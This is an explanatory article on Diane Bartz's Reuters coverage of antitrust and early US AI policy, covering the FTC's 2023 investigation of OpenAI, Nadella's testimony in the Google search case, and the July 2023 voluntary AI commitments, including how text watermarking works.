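# Diane Bartz's Reuters reporting on federal agencies, the White House and AI

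## Diane Bartz, her Reuters beat and how her reports are credited

Diane Bartz covered antitrust, the law against monopolies and other restraints on competition, for the news agency Reuters from 2007 until late 2023 or around the first half of 2024. The U.S. federal agencies that enforce antitrust law are the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices businesses that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the federal government soon turned its attention to AI. Part of its early response came from the agencies Bartz already covered, and she reported on it through 2023, sometimes alone and sometimes with colleagues.

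Using those reports as a record takes some care. Reuters sells its copy to other news outlets, which often print it without the reporter's name or in a version that Reuters replaced later the same day. The government actions the reports cover also vary widely in legal force, from an FTC order, which can bring large fines if a company breaks it, to a promise that the company can drop.

### Career and departure

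Bartz covered foreign and general news before antitrust. According to Talking Biz News, a website that covers business journalists' careers, she worked at Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, from 1991 to 1999, writing and editing English copy on US affairs and translating stories from Spanish and French. She moved to Reuters in 1999 and edited articles from Latin America, Canada and the United States until she began covering antitrust in 2007. She had earlier reported on the war in Bosnia, elections in Mexico, El Salvador and Nicaragua, and a rebel hostage-taking in Peru.

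The same notice announced that she was leaving Reuters. It is undated, but its post number falls between those of two dated posts on the site. *Antitrust reporter Papscun departing Bloomberg Law* (Roush, 2023) is dated October 25, 2023, and *Reuters reporter Schectman departs* (Roush, 2024) is dated June 21, 2024. Bartz was still at work in December 2023. Insurance Journal, a trade publication that reprints Reuters copy, ran her report on Amazon's request to dismiss an FTC lawsuit on December 11. So she left between then and about the middle of 2024. Her Reuters work ended before Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, and other reporters covered what that administration did to AI policy.

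Bartz covered part of Trump's first term from the same beat. In July 2020 Insurance Journal ran her report that the Supreme Court would decide whether the FTC could keep making scam artists give up their gains. That October she and Nandita Bose reported that a House panel had found that four big technology companies had abused their market power.

From June 2022 through January 2023, the reports under Bartz's name in Insurance Journal covered subjects such as Google, Meta, a supermarket merger and drug middlemen. AI first appears in the headlines on February 13, 2023, with a report on lawmakers' interest in ChatGPT. Of the ten reports that Insurance Journal ran from February through June, five concern antitrust suits against Google, three concern AI, and two concern companies paying to settle consumer complaints. In July, a report on cannabis cookies that looked too much like Oreos ran four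 days before one on the FTC's investigation of OpenAI. The mix suggests that Bartz covered AI as one more subject for the agencies she already followed, rather than as a separate beat.

### From search defaults to training data

Her report on Satya Nadella's testimony connects antitrust and AI most directly. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on October 2, 2023 in the Justice Department's case over Google's search engine. The case centered on Google's distribution agreements. In *Microsoft CEO says tech giants battling for content to build AI*, Bartz (2023) reports the government's claim that Google had some 90% of the search market and illegally paid $10 billion a year to phone makers such as Apple, and to wireless carriers, to be the default search engine on their devices.

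The worry is that a default search engine's advantage compounds. If most people keep the default, its owner receives most of the queries, and its engineers use them to improve the results. That makes it harder for a phone maker to pick another search engine. Nadella made a version of this argument when the judge, Amit Mehta, asked why Apple would switch to Microsoft's Bing, the lower-quality product. He replied that Bing's engineers could close the gap if they had access to the queries made on Apple's phones, according to BusinessLIVE (2023), a South African site that ran Reuters copy that day.

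Nadella then applied the argument to AI, which he testified took computing power and data to build. Servers were not an obstacle because Microsoft was happy to pay for them, he said, but publishers were telling him that Google would pay for exclusive rights to their content and that Microsoft would have to match the offer. He said the race to build content libraries for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reminded him of "the early phases of distribution deals". On this view, an exclusive license denies rivals the training data they need, just as a default deal denies them search queries.

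Nadella testified as an interested party, since Microsoft competed with Google in search and had invested heavily in OpenAI. He was relaying what publishers had told him, and Bartz's report contains no reply from Google on the content deals. Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, did challenge the argument about defaults. He said Microsoft had won default status on some Verizon phones in 2008 and on BlackBerry and Nokia phones in 2011, but users had bypassed Bing and searched on Google. Nadella conceded that Bing's share was below 20% even on laptops, most of which run Microsoft's software with Bing as the default.

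Schmidtlein's objection does not fully apply to AI. A phone user can change a default in a few seconds, but a developer without rights to a publisher's archive may have no similar alternative. Exclusivity matters only if developers need permission to train on published text, though. In 2023 they typically scraped it from the internet, and several were sued for doing so, as Fox Business reported in *Tech giants battling for content to train AI, Microsoft CEO says*.

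The story led with AI, while Naishadham (2023), covering the same testimony for the Associated Press in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, opened with Nadella's charge that unfair tactics had made Google dominant in search. The choice to lead with AI still holds up fairly well. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). Mehta ruled against Google that August. His September 2025 remedy barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini AI app as well as its search engine. The court order therefore linked search deals to AI in distribution, though not in the use of publishers' content.

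### Bylines, credit lines and copies

Reuters names a story's writers in the byline at the top, and its editors and anyone who contributed "additional reporting" in the credit line at the bottom. The April 2008 edition of the Reuters *Handbook of Journalism* reserved bylines for people who had done a substantial part of the reporting, and excluded routine write-ups of a statement or press release. Editors were to use double bylines sparingly and never to print more than two names. A second reporter was normally named in the credit line, but usually not just for getting a "no comment" from a company spokesman.

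The two-name limit on bylines had loosened by 2023. In November of that year, Insurance Journal ran a report on Amazon's pricing algorithm with a byline naming Bartz, Arriana McLymore and David Shepardson. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, a later edition of the handbook, still includes the additional-reporting line.

A report with only Bartz's name at the top is hers. If there are two or three names, she is a joint author, and the byline doesn't show who did which part. "Additional reporting by Diane Bartz" means that a colleague's report used something she gathered, but readers can't safely attribute any particular sentence or quotation to her. Even a sole byline is better evidence of who did the reporting than of who chose the words, since editors often help write the later versions. It is not evidence of her opinions either, because Reuters does not let its journalists express their own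 views in news stories.

Other outlets don't always keep Bartz's byline when they republish her Reuters reports. Investing.com ran the Nadella report under "By Diane Bartz". TechCentral, a South African technology site, credited nearly identical text to "Agency Staff" and named her only in the last line. China Daily's Hong Kong site ran it as Reuters' *Microsoft CEO says tech giants battling for content to build AI* (2023), with no reporter's name. Fox Business rewrote the story and noted at the end that Reuters had contributed. The rewrite also changed the meaning. Bartz reported Nadella as saying it was "problematic" if other companies locked up exclusive deals with content makers. In the Fox Business version, making deals with them at all had been problematic.

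An outlet that leaves out the reporter's name does not necessarily break its agreement with the agency. In 2012 Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, complained to the *Guardian* about a story that lacked proper attribution. The Baron's *On giving credit where it is due* (2012) quoted the newspaper's guidelines, which were based on its agency contracts. They called for "Reuters" on verbatim copy and "Staff and agencies" where the paper had used a substantial amount of agency copy, and neither credit included the reporter's name. Republishers can also drop a co-author. Insurance Journal credits the July 2023 report on the OpenAI investigation to Bartz alone, but the byline and credit line on Reuters' own version are better evidence of who worked on it.

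The time of day also affects how a report is credited. Under procedures Reuters set in 2008, it sends out major news first as an alert of about 80 characters. Within five or ten minutes it follows with a "newsbreak" of two or three paragraphs, which carries no byline. Numbered updates come next, the first within half an hour, and each replaces the one before it on clients' screens. A website that has already published an early version may never replace it.

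The Nadella report seems to have been revised during the day. Investing.com first posted it at 9:06 a.m. on October 2 and updated it at 3:57 p.m., and the page's address still contains an earlier headline. BusinessLIVE apparently kept one of the earlier versions, which opens with Nadella dismissing as "bogus" Google's argument that defaults are easy to change and mentions AI only near the end. The later version moves AI to the top and adds the remarks about servers and why exclusive deals are a problem.

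The later version keeps Mehta's question about why Apple would choose the weaker product but omits Nadella's answer, even though under the handbook, reporters should carry the facts of earlier versions into each update. Someone who read only the final version could reasonably conclude that Nadella had no answer.

### What binds a company

Bartz's AI reports deal with three kinds of government action: enforcement of existing law, voluntary commitments and executive orders.

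Enforcement mostly relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and "unfair methods of competition". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Both tests apply regardless of technology, so a chatbot company must meet the same standard as Publishers Clearing House, the sweepstakes business that agreed in June 2023 to pay $18.5 million for misleading consumers. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2024) notes that the FTC relied on the ban on unfair methods of competition in January 2023, when it proposed to outlaw certain agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. Bartz had reported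 that proposal too.

Section 5 applies to a company whether or not the company has agreed to anything, but enforcing it takes a case. In an investigation, the FTC can compel documents and testimony and then close the file without accusing anyone. If it finds a violation, it can bring a case or negotiate a settlement, and the result is often an order with specific terms. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an order that bars it from using facial recognition for five years, Insurance Journal reported. Breaking an FTC order could at that time cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

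The FTC has less power over a first offense. In April 2021, the Supreme Court settled a question Bartz had reported on in 2020, ruling that the agency could not recover consumers' money through the provision it had long used to take wrongdoers straight to court. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time may therefore face restrictions on its future conduct but not have to pay anything for its past conduct.

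The seven AI companies that made voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023 faced no fine simply for breaking them, because no statute backed the pledges. But a company that publicly promises to do something and then doesn't do it may have deceived its customers, which could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC would have to show that the company broke its promise, which is hard to do if the promise was vague.

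An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It affects companies indirectly, for instance by directing an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted, or by changing the terms on which the government buys things. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a 1950 defense production law to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. Because an order needs no vote in Congress, a president can quickly issue one or revoke a predecessor's. An FTC order against a company stays in force when the presidency changes hands, unless the commission reopens it or a court sets it aside.

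## The FTC's warnings about AI and its 2023 investigation of OpenAI

Congress had passed no law on chatbots when ChatGPT became popular. In the spring of 2023, the leaders of the FTC argued that they could act without one because Section 5 and the civil rights laws already covered AI that deceives people or discriminates against them. In July the *Washington Post* revealed that the agency was investigating OpenAI. Reuters covered the warnings in April and May and the investigation in July. Bartz reported the May story alone and the July story with four colleagues. The April story falls within her beat, but the copies on Investing.com, BusinessWorld and Fox News have no byline.

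### The April hearing

The April 18 hearing was about the FTC's budget. The agency wanted $590 million, up $160 million in a year, and Republicans on the House subcommittee spent much of the nearly three hours criticizing how its chair, Lina Khan, ran the agency. Most of what the commissioners said about AI came in a five-minute exchange with Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat. Clarke asked what the FTC was doing about algorithms that discriminate and about scammers who used ChatGPT for phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money.

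Reuters' *US FTC leaders will target AI that violates civil rights* (2023) briefly reports the answers. Khan agreed that AI could turbocharge fraud and said wrongdoing should put companies "on the hook for FTC action". Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said companies using algorithms still had to obey civil rights law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and that it was "not okay" to call an algorithm a black box. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter said the FTC had adapted to new technologies throughout its hundred-year history, and suggested that ChatGPT was no different.

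Khan's warning is narrower in the official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2024 Federal Trade Commission Budget* (2024). In it she refers to AI tools "effectively being designed to deceive people", whereas Reuters reported that she was talking about any wrongdoing. The transcript contains errors, such as "expandability" where Bedoya must have said "explainability", so a stray word would prove little, but this discrepancy changes the scope of the warning. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to deceive people, and a scammer's use of it would not obviously make the company liable under the transcript's wording.

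Reuters also cut Bedoya's sentence short. In the transcript, he objects to companies that say they don't understand their algorithm, "so you're not responsible for it". His main point was that a company is liable for what its algorithm does whether or not its engineers can explain it. He added that some laws demand an explanation. One he named, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

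The Reuters report doesn't mention that the commissioners had limited means to act on these warnings. Slaughter told the subcommittee that the FTC's privacy division had about 50 staff, while the equivalent British office had nearly 1,000. She also said the agency could seek civil penalties only if a company was already under an order, a specific rule applied, or Congress had granted the power for that kind of case.

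### Khan's May article

On May 3 Khan repeated the argument in a *New York Times* opinion piece that went further than her testimony. Bartz (2023) summarized the piece the same day in *U.S. FTC to enforce law to curb risks of artificial intelligence*. The copies on Kitco and Lincoln Daily News both credit Bartz as the only reporter at the end but don't have her name at the top, which fits Reuters' old rule against bylines on routine write-ups of a statement.

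Khan warned that AI could aid fraud and strengthen dominant firms. Generative AI writes fluent English, so it could help scammers produce more specific and convincing phishing emails. AI developers need enormous computing power, and most rent it from a few cloud companies, which could become even more powerful as startups build more AI. Khan also warned that AI tools could help competitors collude to raise prices. The FTC took up that point in March 2024, when it and the Justice Department told a court that hotels could not use pricing algorithms to evade antitrust law.

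Bartz's report ends with its most consequential point, Khan's written statement that the FTC would pursue both scammers and "the upstream firms that are enabling them." A company that sells an AI tool could therefore be liable for what its customers do with it, even if the company deceived nobody itself. The FTC tested that theory the following year against a small company called Rytr, and the case divided the commission.

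Bartz's short report contains no response from a company or a critic, and it leaves out much of Khan's broader argument about competition. According to IAPP's *Khan*, a summary by an association of privacy professionals, she said that with the right policy choices the United States could keep its lead in technology without "race-to-the-bottom business models and monopolistic control".

### How Reuters reported the OpenAI investigation

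The Center for AI and Digital Policy had already asked the FTC to look at OpenAI in a complaint dated March 30, which members added to the April hearing record. The Reuters report on the investigation doesn't mention the complaint, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) notes that an AI ethics group had asked for an inquiry months earlier.

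The *Post* published *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023) at 6:00 a.m. Eastern time on July 13. Investing.com posted the Reuters version at 6:33, apparently also Eastern time, and updated it that evening. An excerpt of the Reuters story on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site lists its authors as Diane Bartz, Mrinmay Dey, Samrhitha Arunasalam, Aditya Soni and Yuvraj Malik.

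Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reports the main facts accurately. That week the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about how it handled the risks of its AI models. Among other things, the FTC asked what the company had done about its products' potential to make "false, misleading, or disparaging" statements about real people. The FTC declined to comment. The reporters credit the *Washington Post* with breaking the story, and note that the FTC had lost in court days earlier when it tried to stop Microsoft from buying the game company Activision Blizzard.

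They also took much of their opening sentence from the *Post*, including the phrase about "putting personal reputations and data at risk", but made two small changes that affect the meaning. Zakrzewski wrote that the FTC was examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, while Reuters wrote that the agency had opened an investigation "on claims" that the company had, which sounds closer to an accusation. Zakrzewski also called the inquiry the most potent regulatory threat yet to OpenAI's business in the United States. Reuters called it the "strongest regulatory threat" to the company yet, without mentioning the country.

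Without that limit, the judgment is doubtful, given other evidence in the same report. In March the Italian regulator had forced ChatGPT offline over alleged breaches of European privacy law. The service returned only after OpenAI agreed to add age checks and let European users keep their information out of its training data. Shutting the product down in one country was surely a stronger threat than asking for documents.

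Within the United States the description was fair because of the orders the FTC could issue. Zakrzewski wrote that the agency could levy fines, but as Slaughter had explained in April, it usually can't for a first violation of Section 5. An order restricting what OpenAI did with its data could have cost the company far more than a fine. In a list of its AI work, the FTC (2025) notes that it had barred several companies, including the photo app Everalbum and Weight Watchers, from training AI models on ill-gotten data. A similar order against OpenAI might have affected the models behind ChatGPT.

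Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that afternoon. Reuters quotes his promise to work with the FTC and reports his statement that OpenAI had built GPT-4, its newest model, on years of safety research and designed its systems to learn about the world rather than about private individuals. It omits his complaint, reported by Search Engine Journal, that it was "very disappointing to see the FTC's request start with a leak" and that this did not help build trust. He added that he was confident the company followed the law.

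### What the FTC asked for

The document was a civil investigative demand, which ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes as a sort of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit. The process is supposed to be confidential, but the *Post* published a redacted copy. The demand covered records going back to June 2020, when OpenAI first offered outside developers access to its models.

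The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI was much broader than the Reuters headline about misleading statements suggests. Weisenberger (2023), in *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc*, quotes its two subjects as "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and unfair or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk, including risk to their reputations. Reuters mentioned only "unfair" practices in describing the inquiry into reputational harm, and leaving out "deceptive" obscures a set of questions about what OpenAI had told its customers.

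The FTC asked OpenAI how it obtained and vetted its training data and how it removed personal information. It also asked how the company refined its models, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust its behavior. Another question was what OpenAI did about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact.

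The FTC asked what checks OpenAI ran before releasing a product. According to Zakrzewski, it also wanted a list of the times the company had held back a large language model because of safety risks. That was a clever request, since the list would show whether OpenAI's testing had ever changed a decision.

The privacy questions were partly about a bug, which OpenAI had disclosed in March, that let some users see the titles of other people's chats and some payment information. OpenAI said the number of people affected was extremely low. The FTC also asked how users could have their data deleted and how OpenAI protected personal information when other businesses connected their software to its models.

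The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz found the questions about advertising most striking. The FTC asked for OpenAI's public statements about its products' accuracy, its warnings about their limits, and any research into how well consumers understood them. These questions are central to a deception case. If OpenAI told people that ChatGPT makes things up, and they understood the warning, the FTC would struggle to show that a false answer had misled them about the product.

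### The dispute over the FTC's authority

Will Rinehart, a researcher at the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah, called the demand "clearly a shakedown", according to NPR's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (2023). He argued that AI could raise American productivity and that Khan had targeted the whole industry.

The charge of a shakedown is weak. The FTC was requesting information, and it had little power to take money from a first offender. Slaughter had told the April hearing that companies were less willing to settle because breaking the law no longer cost them anything. The worry about innovation is more reasonable, since answering 20 pages of questions takes time that engineers could spend on other work. But OpenAI kept releasing new models, so any slowdown is hard to see from outside.

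Adam Kovacevich, who led a technology industry coalition, made a better objection. He told the *Post* that the FTC clearly had authority over data security and misrepresentation, but not so clearly over defamation or the contents of ChatGPT's answers. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed the same point in a September letter to Khan. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*, he argues that Congress had neither banned the speech-related harms in the demand nor authorized the FTC to pursue them. He also accused the agency of making OpenAI "snitch" on users who wrote prompts to get around its rules. He was apparently referring to a request for records of prompt injection, in which someone gives a model text meant to override its instructions. The request was a fairly ordinary security question, although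 the records could well have identified users who had done nothing illegal.

Khan explained the FTC's position in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee on the day the story broke. She cited reports that people's sensitive information had appeared in answers to other people's questions, as well as reports of libel and "flatly untrue things". She said this was "the type of fraud and deception that we're concerned about".

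Of her examples, leaked personal data fell within the FTC's established work, but a false statement about a stranger fit less clearly. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had allegedly said he was accused of embezzling from a foundation. Walters had not relied on the answer, so it is hard to say OpenAI deceived him as a customer. The unfairness test suits such a case better, because people can't avoid being the subject of someone else's chat, though the FTC would still have had to meet the rest of that test. Kovacevich was right that the agency's authority here was unclear, but an investigation would also let it gather the facts needed to find out.

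No court has decided the matter. The FTC's list of its AI work through January 2025 includes no enforcement action against OpenAI, and neither the agency nor the company appears to have announced an outcome since. The lack of a public outcome doesn't clear OpenAI or show that the inquiry is still open.

### The cases the FTC did bring

The FTC's first major AI case after the OpenAI demand was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which settled on December 19, 2023. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the complaint. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer around the store. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality or properly trained its employees. It also said that the company had failed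 to address the risk that errors would disproportionately affect people of a particular race or gender.

Besides the five-year ban, the order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models or algorithms it had derived from them. The FTC described the case as its first over alleged discrimination through automated decisions. The agency also directly applied Bedoya's April warning by holding Rite Aid responsible for the errors of software it had not properly checked. The complaint also alleged that Rite Aid had breached an earlier FTC settlement, so the agency started from a stronger position than it had with OpenAI.

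In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the complaint, never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC accused three other businesses of using claims about AI to sell online storefronts that rarely made the promised profits. It alleged that one of them, Ascend Ecom, had cost consumers at least $25 million.

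All five commissioners, including the two Republicans, supported those four cases, which required no new legal theory. The commission approved the fifth case, against Rytr, by a 3-2 vote. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC said that the reviews contained invented details and that some subscribers had used the tool to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The proposed order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

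The FTC's case against Rytr applied Khan's May 2023 argument about upstream firms by accusing the company of giving other people the means to deceive. The agency's account of the harm was partly a prediction that the service was "likely to pollute the marketplace" with fake reviews. The Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted no.

### The FTC under Trump

Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025 and fired Slaughter and Bedoya that March. FTC orders normally stay in force when the president changes, but in December 2025 the commission reopened the Rytr order, which was about a year old, and set it aside. It concluded that the complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. The commission acted under Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of the agency's Biden-era orders and investigations.

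The agency continued some AI enforcement. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Coyer (2026) reports in the Bloomberg Law article *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* that children's privacy would remain a large part of the agency's enforcement work. The previous year's cases included a $10 million settlement with Disney.

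The FTC (2026) later proposed a policy statement under which AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers, in violation of Section 5. It also argued that federal law could override state laws that require such changes to answers, and gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. The vote was 2-0, and the public had until July 31 to comment.

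The proposal makes the Republican objection of 2023 harder to maintain. Cruz had complained that the FTC was policing a chatbot's output without authority from Congress, and a Republican commission now proposed to judge chatbot output under the same statute. The legal theory is somewhat different because it depends on what companies lead users to expect rather than on injury to the people a chatbot describes. But it has a weakness that the advertising questions to OpenAI had already exposed. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in comments reported by CyberScoop that most large language models come with disclosures about their answers, so the FTC would have trouble proving that anyone was deceived.

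Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to exempt work that stops models from discriminating by race, religion or sex. In April 2023, Bedoya had told companies that civil rights law already barred them from discriminating.

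## The July 2023 voluntary commitments by seven AI companies

On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House, eight days after the *Post* revealed the FTC's investigation of OpenAI. Unlike the FTC, which could compel OpenAI to hand over records, the White House could only ask for promises. Bartz covered the announcement that day with Krystal Hu, a Reuters colleague in New York.

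### What Bartz and Hu reported

In *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, Bartz and Hu lead with watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that its origin can be detected. They then list the companies' promises to test systems thoroughly before release, share information about reducing risks and invest in cybersecurity. Privacy and bias come near the end, along with a pledge to apply AI to problems such as medical research and climate change.

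The reporters write that a watermark might help people spot a faked image of violence or a doctored photo of a politician, but that it was "unclear" how the mark would be evident when people shared the content. A signal that only software can read doesn't help someone scrolling past a fake photo unless the social network checks for it and shows a label. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made something, but a user would first have to suspect the content and then guess which company's tool to try.

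The early version relies on the Biden administration's account of the deal. The only other person it quotes is Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who had called for "comprehensive legislation" in June. The later version came after Biden spoke that afternoon, and it doesn't quote a critic either. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, as Malaysia's *The Star* ran it, opens with his announcement and his description of the pledges as "a promising step". A fuller copy of the later version, iTnews Asia's *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content*, adds praise for Biden from a Microsoft blog post. It also says the United States lagged behind the European Union, whose lawmakers had agreed in June on draft rules that would make systems like ChatGPT disclose AI-generated content.

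Reuters's quotations of Biden mostly match the official transcript, the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), apart from his false starts. One edit went a little too far by dropping a qualification. Biden said emerging technologies "don't have to, but can pose" threats to democracy, while Reuters quotes him as warning of "the threats from emerging technologies".

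### What the companies promised

The White House published a fact sheet and a longer text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out eight commitments. The companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They would guard their unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and use their best systems on society's "greatest challenges".

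Bartz and Hu reduce the promise about model weights to investing in cybersecurity. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The text of the commitments was fairly specific about protecting them, with companies agreeing to limit access to employees whose jobs required it and to set up a program to detect insider threats. The article also leaves out the promises to offer rewards for finding flaws and to publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Leaving out the public reports was a serious omission because they would have given outsiders some way to check on the other promises.

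Neither version mentions how few models the deal covered. Where the commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that this meant the next generation. The watermarking pledge therefore didn't cover any chatbot or image generator available when the deal was announced. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that these commitments never covered.

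In September 2023 the White House announced a second round of commitments, from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered any model more powerful than the company's own current best, so it could apply to firms such as Adobe and IBM, which might never have built the most powerful model in the industry. Its testing terms were looser than those of the first round, though, because companies agreed to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

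### Why text is harder to watermark

Both versions of the Reuters report wrongly say the companies would watermark "all forms of content", with text as the first example. The July commitment covers only "audio or visual content", as Davis Wright Tremaine's summary also says, and the September text kept that limit.

The mistake may come from the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), whose line on watermarking says users should know "when content is AI generated" without specifying the type of content. The German broadcaster DW also reported that the system would include text, although it may have relied on Reuters. Agence France-Presse avoided the error, writing of "watermarks on fabricated images" in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). The error mattered to readers because ChatGPT, the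 product behind much of the public concern, generated text. A teacher who read the Reuters report could have expected a reliable way to check essays for AI writing.

A photo can have millions of pixels, which leaves plenty of room for a watermark. Software can make some pixels very slightly lighter and others very slightly darker, in a pattern set by a secret key. People don't notice, but a detector with the key can add up the differences across the whole picture. Because so many pixels carry the signal, it can often survive some cropping or compression.

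A word can't be subtly altered the way a pixel can, so a text watermark has to affect which words the model chooses. A language model writes by picking one word, or piece of a word, at a time from a set of likely candidates. In one method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in half at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose words from one half. A detector with the same key repeats the division and counts how many words came from the favored half.

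Ordinary writing should draw about 50% of its words from the favored half of the vocabulary. Suppose the watermark raises that share to 65%. A 200-word passage would then contain 130 favored words instead of the expected 100, and well under one in 10,000 unwatermarked passages would contain that many by chance. A 20-word message would contain 13 instead of 10, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. The method can therefore work on an essay but be nearly useless on a short scam message.

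It also works badly when the model has little choice of words. If someone asks for the capital of France, nudging the model away from "Paris" makes the answer wrong. Rewriting a passage, by hand or with another chatbot, also replaces the words that carry the signal.

The commitments also let companies use provenance data, a record of origin attached to a file, instead of a watermark. That doesn't help much with text either, because people usually copy a chatbot's words without any file. Images can lose their records too, for example when someone takes a screenshot.

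### Was it a win for regulation?

The Reuters report says the deal "is seen as a win" for the administration's effort to regulate AI, but doesn't say by whom. Zakrzewski, for one, called it the White House's "most ambitious step to date" on the risks of AI, and Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, reported that campaigners applauded the deal while pressing for enforceable rules. The deal was an achievement because it got seven companies, several of them direct rivals, to accept the same text about two months after Biden had met with AI executives.

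In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said of the deal, "there's no teeth here. This is not regulation." She suspected the wording was vague because the companies would not have agreed to anything firmer. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help write the test "by which they will be graded".

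O'Brien and Miller (2023) write near the top of their Associated Press story, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They also quote James Steyer, the head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies had failed to honor such pledges in the past. The gap in oversight affected the whole agreement, while the one Bartz and Hu had noticed was in the watermarking plan.

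Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, replied in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that the pledges were "just a start." He promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them and said the country also needed legislation. The most obvious lever was the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Calling the deal a first step was a fair defense in July 2023, when Congress was not close to passing a law, but that defense depended on binding rules coming later. Biden issued an executive order that October, but Congress never turned the pledges into law. Calling the deal "a win" was reasonable if it meant that the administration had secured the companies' cooperation, but it overstated what the deal achieved as regulation.

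### How far the companies kept their word

The most detailed assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found a mixed record. The researchers scored the 15 companies from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

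The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Inflection 37% and Apple 13%. The original seven averaged 69%, while the September group averaged below 45%.

The companies did best on watermarking and provenance, the promise that led the Reuters report. They averaged 92%, but many earned their points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed an industry standard for attaching records of origin to files.

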